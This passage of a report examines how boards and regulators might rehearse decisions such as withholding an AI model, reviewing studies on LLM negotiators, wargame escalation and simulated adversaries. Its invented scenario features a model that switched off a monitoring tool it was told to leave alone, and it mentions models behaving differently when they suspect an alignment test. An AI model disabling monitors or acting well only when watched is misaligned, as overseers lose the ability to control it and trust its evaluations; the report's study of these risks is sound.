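Neither result looks much like how people negotiate. In the American procedure that Andric imitated, where an agency invites affected parties to negotiate a rule, about a third of proceedings reach full consensus. A committee would have concluded from the first version that its researchers and lender never settle, and from the second that they nearly always do, when both results reflected the notebook rather than the parties.

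Holding out may have been sensible, since the authority would decide anyway and delay carried no penalty. Andric replies that simple programs following textbook bargaining strategies reached agreement in most games under the same rules. This proves that agreement was possible, but it is weaker evidence that real people would have agreed, because the programs had instructions to make concessions.

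Reading the games would not have exposed the problem. Andric also switched on the models' reasoning mode, which lets them reason privately before answering. In the electricity scenario, one model then softened its position in 93% of games and never took the same path twice, yet all 15 games ended without a deal. Directors who read three or four of them would have found the arguments varied and lifelike.

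### Agents that see their own wishes in the other side

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated negotiators understand each other. Pairs of agents negotiated five issues in a job offer or a supply contract. Each side had a private table of points showing how much it valued every option, so the researchers could calculate the value of all 3,125 possible deals. On one issue, both sides wanted the same option and only had to notice that they agreed.

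The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but the deals lost an average of 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. A deal picked at random from those both sides would accept loses 24.1%, so negotiating recovered less than four percentage points. On the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, 76.6% of deals missed it, about the same rate as random deals.

To find out why, Li and colleagues kept the records fixed and asked a model 2,880 questions about them, changing one thing at a time. When the model's own points matched those of the negotiator it was reading about, it correctly named that negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time. When its points were opposed to the negotiator's, it was right 51.6% of the time, although it was reading the same words. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by about five percentage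 points, and calling the negotiator senior or junior had no effect. The model's stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

Human negotiators are also known to assume a conflict where none exists, and the study had no human players, so the agents may have been no worse than people. All the answers also came from one model, and another might do better. The result still matters for a board, because the outcome of a game about a dismissal depends on who misunderstands whom. A simulated lender might misread the staff because its prompt mentions a loan, and the game would then go wrong for a reason that doesn't exist in the real company.

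### Right direction, wrong spread

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared language models' answers with people's on tasks from nine published experiments on how managers order stock, bid in auctions and share forecasts. The models usually reproduced the main effect, such as sellers setting a higher minimum price when there are more bidders. But the models' answers were often spread out quite differently from people's.

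If that carries over, a board could trust a simulation more when it compares two announcements than when it estimates the odds of an outcome under either one. The model might correctly predict that researchers are less likely to resign if the committee publishes its reasons, but still be far off on how many would resign. The committee needs that number to know whether the company can keep running. Even the encouraging half of the result needs some caution, because the original experiments were public and the models' training data may have included accounts of them. Adjusting the models' settings brought their answers closer to the human ones, but a board has no human answers about its own dispute to guide such adjustments.

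Most of these models have since been replaced by much more capable ones. The newer models may not be better at imitating people, though, because training a model to find the best answer may make it worse at giving the answers ordinary people give. Andric cites research in which this kind of training improved models' abilities but made their responses less like those of humans, and one study that found the opposite.

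### A Russia that never lost its temper

In the George Mason test in November 2025, 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*).

The model played the opponent well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. These moves split the attachés over whether to press on or hold back. A safety board would want a simulated chief executive to divide its directors in the same way before the real one does.

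The model was less convincing as a portrait of Russia. Four specialists on the country reviewed the game afterwards, and one called the model logical and measured, though people don't always see the Kremlin that way. The model never made a direct nuclear threat or tried a private approach from one leader to another. Wolfe blames its training and the prompt, which penalised escalation. Some participants felt that Russia kept adding pressure whatever NATO did.

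The model also made factual mistakes. It declared a safety zone under a shipping treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Only the first mistake could pass for realism, since a government might well bluff about a treaty.

A model playing a dismissed chief executive might similarly write the directors a well-argued letter when a real one would phone investors at midnight. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models would fix this. She thinks even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. The reviewers could judge only whether the moves looked plausible, and Wolfe accepts that the accuracy of the moves is inherently difficult to check.

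### Where does the escalation come from?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had leading models play against each other as the heads of two invented nuclear powers. The models threatened, bluffed and produced about 760,000 words of reasoning. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Human officials in old American wargames were very reluctant to use them, although they were playing different scenarios.

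Earlier studies had similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, which all escalated in some form and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

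Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie objected to games between models altogether in War on the Rocks. They argue that calling such a game a wargame is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people think. They also distrust the models' training text, which contains much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down.

The first objection is right about what Payne's games can reveal about presidents, but it doesn't rule out using models to forecast. If simulated staff accurately predicted what real staff would do, a board could use them regardless of how they did it. So the dispute depends on how accurate the predictions are, which none of these nuclear games measured.

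League and Dawson (2026) suggest in War on the Rocks that the escalation behind the second objection comes from the players' objectives rather than the models' disposition. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they ran their own game about two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute. Their models kept choosing ways out of the crisis until League and Dawson changed the game itself. They ran each of three versions only a few times and say that this cannot settle the question. The George Mason game fits their suggestion, since a prompt that penalised escalation produced a cautious Russia, but it used a different model and a different crisis.

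The practical problem for a safety board is that it doesn't know what produced a result. If simulated researchers walk out in most runs, the cause could be something true about researchers, something in the training text (which is full of articles about OpenAI's staff revolt), or a line in the prompt telling them to "protect your values at all costs". The board can test the effect of the prompt by rewriting it. It should also try changes that shouldn't affect the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) fixed nine rounds of a crisis, asked models to choose the tenth move, and varied only the language of the question.

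A model might also play differently if it treats the game as a test of its own conduct, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. Simulated staff who behave well for this reason would mislead a board preparing for a staff revolt.

### Five ways such a game could mislead a board

Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl take the strictest position. In *Position* (2026), they argue that no wargame using language models should inform planning, policy or a crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They don't think ordinary benchmarks can provide that evidence. They worry that the model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. For now, they would use such games only to stress-test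 AI systems that advise decision-makers.

They name five failure modes. Each example below applies one reading of a term to the invented committee and includes a check that might catch the failure.

| Failure mode | How it could happen in the committee's game | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | The chair already wants to release the model. She runs 200 games, shows the directors the 30 that ended in a walkout, and says the simulation advised against withholding it | Write down the number of runs, and what would count as a warning, before starting |
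| Adjudication opacity | The umpire model rules that the lender calls in its loan. Its explanation sounds reasonable, but nobody can tell whether that was the real basis for the ruling | Ask which clause of the contract allows it, and read the clause |
| Role collapse | By the third turn, the researchers, the chief executive and the lender all propose a phased release with outside review, because one model is playing all of them | Remove the names and see whether a reader can tell who made which move |
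| Escalation through adjudication | The researchers ask for a meeting. The umpire's summary calls their letter an ultimatum, so the chief executive dismisses the people who wrote it | Pass on the parties' exact words as well as the summary |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every run repeats 2023, with an open letter and a job offer from a partner. In none of them does the ministry threaten to take over the company's computers | Ask people who know the company for moves, and count those that no run produced |

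Human wargames can fail in most of these ways, and nobody demands a safety case for them. Umpires distorted the results of military games long before computers could play, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies that lesson to AI judges. With a model, a chair can also rerun the game overnight until it produces the answer she wants, with a percentage attached.

Matlin and Riedl's rule still seems too broad if it demands a safety case for every use of a simulation. That demand is reasonable when a board wants to cite a simulation as a reason to release a dangerous model, but it is a lot to ask of a director who only wants to check whether she has forgotten anything.

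### Suggesting moves or estimating odds

If a model suggests that the lender could hold back its next payment, a director can check the loan agreement, so a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. The director has no such document for checking a frequency, such as 180 of 300 runs ending in a walkout. That 60% describes how one model responds to one set of prompts, and a different notebook or objective might have made it 5% or 95%.

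So it is safer to have the directors write down the counter-moves they expect, then run the game to look for any they missed. They should not use how often a move came up to decide whether it stays on the list, because a move that appears in every run may just be the most common one in the model's training data. Even a move that appears in only one run is worth checking if the party really could make it.

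The model's list of moves may be incomplete. None of these studies counted how many realistic moves a model found that informed people had overlooked, so even the case for this use rests mostly on mistakes being easy to catch. The attachés' arguments over the Russian platform come closest to direct evidence. A long list can also do some harm if forty invented threats distract the directors from the lender's phone call, or if the directors worry less about a move because it isn't on the list.

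### A test against real disputes

None of the studies described here compared the decisions of simulated parties with those that real parties later made. Kesten Green's experiments did this for human role-players, and the same design would work for models. It would need different disputes, though, because Green published the outcomes of his eight and models have probably been trained on them.

Disguising a real dispute might keep models from relying on what they have read about it. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) tried this by moving a dispute between Turkey and Greece to an invented Cerulean Sea. But a model may still recognize the dispute, and changing the names also keeps it from using legitimate knowledge about the parties. It would be better to test models without internet access on disputes that ended after their training data did. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September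 2026 would qualify for any model whose training data stops before then.

The test could run like this:

1. The organisers fix a rule for choosing disputes, such as every hostile takeover bid and contested dismissal of a chief executive at large companies in a given half-year. They then can't pick the cases that suit them.
2. Before each dispute ends, one person describes it and another lists the possible outcomes, including "something else". This avoids the hindsight in most of Green's lists.
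3. Copies of a model role-play the dispute, and so do groups of people. A separate copy of the model simply reads the description and picks an outcome.
4. When the dispute ends, the organisers score all three.

The test needs a copy of the model that only reads and does not role-play. If that copy forecasts as well as the role-play does, the simulated staff and lenders add nothing to the forecast, and the board could ask the model one question instead.

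Twenty disputes would be enough to tell whether the simulation beats guessing. With about three options per dispute, a guesser who is right 30% of the time would get ten or more right in about 5% of tests. A method as good as Green's role-players, right 60% of the time, would do so in 87%. Telling whether role-play beats simply asking the model would take many more disputes. If the accuracies were 60% and 45%, then by a standard calculation each method would need to be tested on about 170 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though using the same disputes for both would probably reduce that number.

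The organisers could check the simulated odds at the same time. They would take all the disputes where about 40% of simulated runs ended in a walkout, and see whether about four in ten of those disputes actually did. If so, a board could start to treat the percentages as forecasts, at least for disputes like the ones tested. It would have to keep repeating the check, because developers replace their models every few months and a new one may play the staff differently.

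## How would a safety board or regulator run such an exercise?

Company boards already rehearse for campaigns by activist investors, who buy shares and then press for new directors or a new strategy. Spencer Stuart's *Lessons from Directors* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 175 directors, reports that the best-prepared boards hold tabletop exercises and mock campaigns. Corporate Board Member's *Preparing For An Activist Investor* recommends an exercise every year, plus a response plan for an "ambush", a public attack without warning. In *What to Do When an Activist Shows Up* (2025), lawyers at Sidley Austin use simulations to test company spokespeople, because an unprepared one can give the activist useful quotations. Much of this advice comes from firms that sell such preparation, and none of these sources compares boards that rehearsed with boards that didn't.

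*Dealing with Activist Hedge Funds and Other Activist Investors* (Lipton, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 tactics that activists use, including lawsuits, surveys of former employees and private investigators who compile dossiers on directors. This list of opponents' moves is probably the most useful part for a safety board. The paper also recommends choosing the response team in advance and holding an occasional "fire drill", which directors need not attend.

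A safety board shouldn't copy the team itself, which is built around the chief executive and other senior managers. Lipton and colleagues assume the board and management are on the same side, and treat a split between them as something the activist wants to cause. When a safety board stops a release, the chief executive may be its main opponent. The board would need its own lawyer and spokesperson, and its directors would have to attend the drill.

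The procedure described here combines that practice with methods from military handbooks and RAND's exercises. Nobody has tested the whole combination. In the invented example used throughout, an AI developer has finished a model that switched off a monitoring tool it was told to leave alone. It did so in 7 of 200 safety test trials, and the company's limit is 1. The safety board plans to withhold the model for 90 days.

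### Write an order that someone else could carry out

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* gives 11 steps for designing a game meant to inform a decision. The first is to state the question, the second is to decide how to use the results, and the scenario comes sixth. For a board, the second step means writing down which parts of the decision it is still willing to change. If it isn't willing to change any, the exercise can be useful practice, but it can't improve the decision.

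FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, found this out at the end of the Cold War. After more than two years of discussion about merging with a division of General Dynamics, it commissioned a wargame. The players couldn't strike a deal, but they found a better partner in a division of Harsco. According to the handbook, FMC's forceful head had the game repeated several times with different assumptions, and the result stayed the same. When he eventually asked why nobody had told him the merger was such a dumb idea, an employee replied that it was because the idea had been his.

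The head in the handbook's example did change his mind, and the handbook presents this as open-mindedness. But a head who is free to order new runs can keep going until one supports his view, so the board should fix the number of runs before the first one starts.

The invented board's first draft reads "withhold the model pending further tests". Eight groups would interpret that in eight ways, because it doesn't cover use inside the company or name the person who tells the staff. The second draft is an order that a stranger could carry out:

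- From 9 a.m. on Monday, nobody may release the model or use it inside the company, except to repair and retest it.
- The chair tells the chief executive at 8 a.m., and the company announces the delay at 9 a.m. without giving reasons.
- The order lapses after 90 days unless the board renews it.

Next, the organisers list the parties and what each could do within the 90 days. They should cite the source of each power, such as a contract clause or a voting right, so that players don't invent powers the real party lacks.

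| Party | What it wants | Levers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | A launch on schedule | Briefing staff and the press, commissioning a rival test, asking shareholders to replace directors |
| Research staff | Work they believe in, and shares that keep their value | Open letter, slower work, resignation |
| Lead investor | Growth | Delaying an instalment due on day 45 |
| Cloud partner | Prompt payment | Demanding money in advance, reducing reserved computing power |
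| Ministry that uses the developer's models | Reliable supply | Moving contracts, public criticism, private pressure |

According to the handbook, leaving a role unfilled can invalidate a whole game. If the organisers can't find someone who understands cloud contracts, they should say so in the report rather than give the role to whoever is free.

### Write the briefs and record the forecasts

One person writes the brief, and another writes a second version without seeing the first. Four groups use each version. A fact is less likely to be left out of both versions than out of one, and the board can compare the two sets of groups to see whether their behaviour depends on which version they read.

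The person who proposed the order should not write either brief. A good way to check that each brief is neutral is to ask somebody who opposes the delay whether they could argue their case from it. In this example, their best points are that all seven failures came from one unusual test set-up and that a less careful rival may release a similar model first, so each brief would need to include both.

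The organisers then define the responses they will count. "Investors delay funding" could mean an angry phone call or a missed payment, so they define it as a payment that arrives at least a week late. They also include a "something else" category. The players should not see the list, because it would discourage them from finding moves the board has missed. Kesten Green's role-players did see a list of possible decisions, so his accuracy figures are a weaker guide to how well this game will predict.

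Before the game, each director privately writes down a probability for every response. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* similarly combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. The invented directors' median forecasts are 50% for a protest letter, 20% for delayed funding and 10% for tougher terms from the cloud partner. The forecasts need a dated record because directors who later read that there were six protest letters will easily believe they had predicted them.

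Finally, the organisers test the game on one group and discard the results. Problems are easy to fix at this stage, but if the game changes after the third run, the first three runs can no longer be counted with the later ones. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, describe an exercise that RAND held six times in five months and revised as it went. Those revisions were a sensible way to clarify a new problem, but they would make a count of responses unreliable. They also observed that participants nearly always became more worried about the threat as the series went on. A board should expect the same and give more weight to what its players did than to how alarmed they felt afterwards.

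### Cast the groups and keep them apart

Eight groups of seven people will play. In each group, one person plays the board, two play the research staff, and the other four play the chief executive, the lead investor, the cloud partner and the ministry.

The directors do not play, because they know which answer they want, other players may defer to them, and they would carry what they learned in one run into the next. They could play a ninth run for practice once the count is complete. The company's managers do not play either, since some of them would be rehearsing against their own board. Former researchers from other developers and a retired negotiator of cloud contracts would be better choices, although every extra player makes a leak more likely.

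Before they talk, the two staff players separately write down whether they would sign a letter and whether they would resign. This is a small precaution against treating a loud protest as a mass resignation, but two people still won't behave like several hundred employees.

The game has three turns, covering the first day, the first week and the first quarter. A letter would probably appear in the first week, but the investor's instalment isn't due until day 45, so a game that stopped after the first week would miss it. Three turns should fit into half a day, because RAND plays two in two hours.

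Each party may take only one action per turn. This rule comes from matrix games, in which players argue for what they want to happen and a facilitator judges how likely it is. Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, a beginner's matrix game about unrest in an invented city, explains that having to choose makes players reveal their priorities. A chief executive who can't both brief the press and commission a rival test on the same day has to decide which matters more. The rule suits the third turn less well because that turn lasts nearly 12 weeks, so the organisers could allow two actions there.

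Players can negotiate privately between turns. A notetaker records what each side asked for and why a deal failed, because the reason may be more useful to the board than the outcome. According to Smith and colleagues, RAND's notetakers also record needs that players imply but don't state.

When RAND designed its "Day After" method, it considered live opponents but decided against them. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) explains that two-sided games might develop so differently that nobody could compare the players' strategies, and that staff busy running a game would have less time to watch it. Instead, RAND had groups of six to 12 people write a memo advising the president at each stage.

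A board needs to keep live opponents because it wants to see their counter-moves. It can keep the runs fairly comparable by giving every group the same opening order, turn lengths and injects (events the organizers introduce during play). The groups will still face different situations by the third turn, so comparisons are most reliable in the early turns.

### Limit what the umpire decides

The handbook describes four kinds of adjudication. An umpire can rely on judgement, follow fixed rules, follow rules but overrule them when necessary, or seek agreement among everyone present. Fixed rules need data about AI developers that nobody has, and pure judgement would give the umpire too much influence over eight games. Rules that the umpire can overrule are probably the best choice, as long as the notetaker records any result the umpire overrules.

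The most important rule is that umpires never decide what a player's party does. Professional Wargaming calls it a common error to argue that another player's character has agreed to something when that player is in the room. A chief executive who wants the investor's support has to ask the investor. The umpire rules only on events that no player controls, such as whether the press obtains a letter.

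Suppose the player acting as chief executive says that two large customers will cancel their contracts. He gives reasons, the other players give reasons against, and the umpire throws out the weak ones. The player then rolls two dice and, if he has more reasons left than his opponents, adds the difference. The customers cancel if the total is at least seven. The chance of this is 58% if both sides have the same number of reasons, 72% if he leads by one and 92% if he leads by three.

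Those odds favour whoever proposes an action, and a fluent player can improve them. The guide also suggests rolling three dice and needing ten or more as an even chance, but the probability is actually 62.5%. An even chance requires 11 or more. More importantly, no dice roll is evidence about real customers. The board should mark every result that depended on a roll and count it only if a player later made a free choice because of it.

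Umpires should write down each ruling and apply it again if the same question comes up in a later run. They should also let unlucky results stand. The handbook warns that moving results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is, and a board needs to know what would happen if the letter leaked on the worst possible day.

### Read the counts

These are the invented results. The first four groups used one brief and the last four used the other.

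| Run | Brief | Staff publish a protest letter | Investors delay funding | Cloud partner tightens terms | Order lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Yes | No | No | Day 90 |
| 2 | First | Yes | Yes | No | Day 90 |
| 3 | First | Yes | No | No | Day 90 |
| 4 | First | No | Yes | No | Day 90 |
| 5 | Second | Yes | Yes | Yes | Day 38 |
| 6 | Second | Yes | Yes | Yes | Day 52 |
| 7 | Second | Yes | No | Yes | Day 90 |
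| 8 | Second | No | No | No | Day 90 |
| **Total** | | **6 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **3 of 8** | |

The cloud partner tightened its terms in three of eight runs, or 38%. Eight runs give only a rough estimate of how often this would happen across a very large number of similar role-plays. The usual 95% range for that share is about 9% to 76%. If the share were 9%, three or more of eight runs would end this way about 2.5% of the time. If it were 76%, three or fewer would do so about 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives 35% to 97% for the letter and 16% to 84% for delayed funding.

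Even the ranking of the three responses by frequency could be due to chance. If a letter and tighter terms each had a 50% chance of occurring in every run, their totals would still differ by three or more about a fifth of the time. None of the eight groups had the ministry move its contracts, but that result is compatible with a rate as high as 37%, so the board can't dismiss that response.

These ranges describe what similar players would do with similar briefs, not the probability that the real cloud partner will tighten its terms. More runs would narrow the ranges but wouldn't correct a mistake in the briefs. Millot and colleagues disclaimed any statistical relevance for their findings, even though more than 200 people had taken part.

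A director who had forecast 10% should therefore not switch to 38%. As a rough method, the director can treat the original forecast as if it rested on ten past cases, one of which ended in tighter terms. Eight runs that share briefs and rulings might be worth about three independent ones, so they add three cases, of which 3 × 3/8, or about 1.1, ended in tighter terms. The new forecast is (1 + 1.1) / (10 + 3), or about 16%. Both weights, ten and three, are guesses, but in choosing them the director has to state how much the game should count.

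The most useful result in the table is that all three cases of tighter terms came from the second brief. Chance alone would put all three under the same brief about one time in seven, so the pattern might mean nothing. But the organisers compare the briefs and find that only the second mentions a clause letting the cloud partner demand payment in advance if a launch slips by more than 60 days. The board needs to read the real contract to see whether it contains that clause, since more runs wouldn't answer that question. If the clause is there, the first four groups were missing a fact that mattered. Otherwise, the board learns very little from the three cases of tighter terms.

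The last column shows that the stand-in board lifted the order early in only two runs, the ones in which the investor and the cloud partner both acted. When only one of them acted, the board kept the order in place. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but the notes show that the stand-ins gave in because nobody had told them how long the company's cash would last.

### Hold the premortem, then revise the order

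The organisers should wait until at least the day after the last run to brief the board. OPAnalytics' *The Executive Team*, a set of wargaming course notes, recommends a quick first report that paraphrases what participants said, so they can correct it. It also warns against committing to a contentious result in the heat of the moment, because a later review may find it flawed.

While they wait, the directors hold a premortem on the order. They do this before reading the counts so that they don't copy the game's answers. It can also bring out doubts of their own that the stand-ins could not know about. In the example, two directors write that they lost their nerve when the chief executive produced a second test that the model had passed. None of the eight groups raised this, because both briefs stated as fact that the model had failed. The directors then spend the same length of time on a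 second premortem, this time on releasing the model.

They revise the order only at this point. They need stronger evidence for changes that take more work or give up more safety. Reading a contract takes an afternoon, so a single run is reason enough to do it. Cutting the delay to 30 days would give up much of the safety benefit, and four delayed payments in eight games are far too little evidence to justify that.

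| What the exercise found | Change to the order | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| In five of the six runs with a letter, the staff players complained that they had heard the news from the press | The chair tells the research and safety teams at 8.30, before the public announcement | The chair, on the day |
| In the same five runs, they said the board had given no reasons | The announcement gives the result (7 failures in 200 trials, against a limit of 1) and says what the retest will measure, without explaining how the model evaded the monitor | The director with technical expertise, three days before |
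| Investors delayed funding in four runs | Check whether the instalment depends on a release date, and arrange enough credit to cover a 60-day delay | The finance director, with a report to the board's own lawyer, a week before |
| The cloud partner tightened terms in three runs | Read the contract, ask for a waiver if the clause exists, and finish the first retest by day 50 | The board's lawyer, a week before |
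| The stand-ins gave in twice, and two directors doubted the test | Agree on the conditions for reversal, and have an outside laboratory repeat the test | The full board, before the vote |

The investor isn't among the people told early. If the developer's shares trade in the United States, Regulation Fair Disclosure limits what it can tell selected investors before it tells the public. Cooley's *A New Prep Playbook* advises companies to train for that rule and to assume that anything they write could become public. The chair can still phone the investor right after the public announcement at nine.

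The conditions for reversal need the most care, because the board will be under pressure when it has to apply them. The invented board agrees to release the model early if it passes two retests run by the outside laboratory. It will also reconsider if so many security staff resign that the company can no longer protect the model from theft, because the delay would then create its own danger. The number of signatures on a staff letter isn't a condition, because even 700 signatures don't make the model safer, and the retests should reveal any flaw the staff have found in the test.

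Two or three new groups should then play the revised order. They can't show that the revisions are an improvement, but they may find a new response that the revisions prompt. In the example, the staff players now have the test results, and one asks why the board allowed the company's previous model to be released after a similar failure, which the board should be ready to explain before Monday.

Some weaknesses can't be fixed in time for this decision. RAND's original method ended with "the day before", a step in which players went back months or years and asked what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. For the board, that might mean removing the 60-day clause when the cloud contract comes up for renewal. These changes belong on a separate list with later deadlines so that they don't delay the ones needed by Monday.

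Every change needs someone responsible for making it and someone else to check that it was made. The follow-up to Exercise Cygnus failed at this step. The handbook gives a more successful example from 1905, when Major General Grierson ran a five-month wargame about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. The army reworked its plans, partly because one of the game's designers made sure Parliament heard the results. The handbook overstates the game's influence when it also credits it with the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed in 1904.

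### Adapt it for a regulator

A regulator can follow most of these steps, but it usually can't surprise the company. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has a right to be heard before the European Commission orders it to restrict or withdraw the model, and it normally gets at least ten working days to respond. The Commission's game should therefore start with the notice rather than the order, because the developer will have had time to hire lawyers and call its home government before the order arrives.

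Regulators also have to keep an open mind. English courts, for example, can quash a decision if the authority had already made up its mind before it consulted. If officials had spent a day in an exercise withdrawing a named company's model eight times before hearing from the company, its lawyers would certainly want the notes, to look for evidence that the decision was prejudged.

The safest approach is to run the exercise before any case is open, with a fictional developer and several possible remedies, and without the officials who would decide a real case. A fictional developer makes the exercise less realistic because it has no real contracts to check, but the organisers can recover some realism by basing the developer on several companies' public filings.

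An outside host can help separate the exercise from the regulator's casework. Canada's Privy Council Office, for example, co-hosted its AI exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Former employees of AI developers and lawyers who have fought regulators could play the company.

Inviting current companies is more difficult. If only one takes part, it learns how the regulator thinks, and its rivals can fairly complain. If all of them do, each has a reason to exaggerate how it would react, since a company that quits the market in the game may persuade officials not to issue the order in real life. Air Force Times' *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* proposes a matrix game about cryptocurrency scams that would include financial regulators, banks and technology companies. That seems reasonable for fraud, which most of them want to stop. If the regulator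 is deciding whether to withdraw one company's product, it would be better to hear from companies through an ordinary consultation.

The developer's player should have at least four responses available:

| Response | What the developer might do | What the regulator can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Answer every request on the last permitted day, and argue that an updated version is a different model | A definition that covers updates, and a separate deadline for each item |
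| Litigation | Ask a court to suspend the order until the case ends | A short file of evidence that a judge could read in a day, and a narrower order to fall back on |
| Withdrawal from the market | Remove all its models, including ones hospitals rely on, and blame the regulator | A list of critical users, and a transition period for them |
| Lobbying | Ask its home government to threaten tariffs, or legislators to cut the regulator's powers | An agreement with ministers on who will answer, and what the regulator may lawfully tell them |

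These responses take longer than a staff revolt, so the turns might cover the notice period, the first three months and the following 18 months. The umpire will need a lawyer's estimate of whether a court would suspend the order, because that ruling could decide the game. If the court suspends it, the model stays on sale for months and the regulator has to decide how else to protect people.

Regulators should also be careful not to weaken an order just because the developer resisted it in the exercise, since companies would soon learn that they can get orders weakened by threatening to sue. If the developer sues in five out of eight runs, the regulator has a good reason to prepare its evidence.

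### Judge an exercise from outside

Investors, journalists and legislators may hear only that a board "conducted an exercise", which could mean almost anything. Jeffrey Brown, in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, warns that many boards assume an AI incident will resemble a cyberattack and could rehearse the wrong scenario. The handbook tells organisers to record every design decision and the reason for it, so a well-run exercise should leave documents that answer most of the questions below. Bad answers are a reason to ignore the lessons the board reports, though good answers don't guarantee a good forecast.

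1. Before play began, did the board write down what it was willing to change?
2. Did the directors record their own forecasts, with a date, before the first run?
3. Did someone who opposed the decision read the briefs and accept them as fair?
4. Did people independent of the board and management play the other parties, and could they refuse to cooperate?
5. Did the organisers fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, including the uneventful ones?
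6. Does the report separate what players chose from what the umpire ruled?
7. Does it avoid presenting the counts as the odds of a real event?
8. Which parts of the decision changed, who owned each change, and did they finish on time?

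## What are the costs of rehearsing a decision, and when does it not help?

The invented game about withholding a model needs 56 players, and the organisers and notetakers bring the total to about 60. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of leaking the plan before the board acts. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If only the board's four directors know the plan, it is about 4%. The 1% is a guess, but at any plausible figure a full rehearsal is much harder to keep quiet than a board meeting.

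### Keeping the plan secret

A chief executive who hears of the order a week early can brief the staff first, ask shareholders to replace directors, or promise the model to an important customer. At a listed company, the players would also hold information that could move the share price, so they would have to agree not to trade.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. OpenAI's directors kept their plan from almost everyone, so they never tested it on the people whose reaction decided the outcome. A board can include more than four people and fewer than 60, but every way of limiting leaks involves a tradeoff.

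| Remedy | How it limits the damage | What the board loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside players | No employee, lender or investor hears of the plan | Knowledge of the company, and some control over who talks |
| Disguised case | Players believe the dispute concerns an invented company | Real contracts and personalities |
| Yearly rehearsal of a type of decision | A leak reveals only that the board prepares for such decisions | Facts that matter this month, such as a payment due in six weeks |
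| Premortem among directors | Nobody new learns anything | A live opponent |

Disguising whose information a game uses works badly in a small industry. The most useful finding in the invented game was a clause in a cloud contract. The organisers could keep the clause and change the names and sums, but a retired negotiator who had worked on such contracts might still guess whose contract it was.

The best compromise is probably for the board to practise withholding a model or dismissing an executive every spring, whether or not it is considering either. If it held exercises only when it was about to act, the invitations would reveal its plans. When a real decision comes up, the directors can hold a premortem on the details by themselves.

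### What shareholders and courts could read

Shareholders of a Delaware company often use their right to inspect its books and records, under Section 220 of the state's corporation law, before deciding whether to sue, as Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains. In March 2025 Delaware limited this right to a list of formal documents that excludes informal email, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). The list includes board and committee minutes and materials provided to directors (Perkins Coie (2025)). Shareholders could therefore probably inspect an after-action report that directors read before voting to withhold a model, but not the umpire's notes.

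The company may redact irrelevant passages and restrict how shareholders use the rest, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). A court can order the company to produce more records if it has no proper minutes, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need. So a board that takes no minutes to hide an exercise may have to hand over its emails.

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to make such a request, but state attorneys general supervise charities and can demand documents. A lawsuit against either company would expose more than an inspection. Mondaq's *The Basics on Books and Records and SB 21* contrasts the narrow inspection right with the broad discovery that litigants usually get, which can cover emails, drafts and players' testimony.

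A lawyer's presence may not keep an exercise confidential, though boards sometimes hope it will. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made mainly to obtain legal advice. The Sedona Conference's *Privilege and Protection in the Cybersecurity Context* (2020) applies that rule to tabletop exercises about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning should hold for AI. After a breach at the health insurer Premera, a court refused to protect security reports written in the normal course of business, even if lawyers had supervised the work. Another protection covers documents prepared because of a lawsuit or a real threat of one, so it rarely covers an exercise held before anything has gone wrong. Capital One failed to protect even a report written after a breach, because the court believed that the bank would have commissioned it anyway (Armstrong Teasdale's *Cybersecurity Incident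 Reports and Lessons Learned From Recent Court Decisions*).

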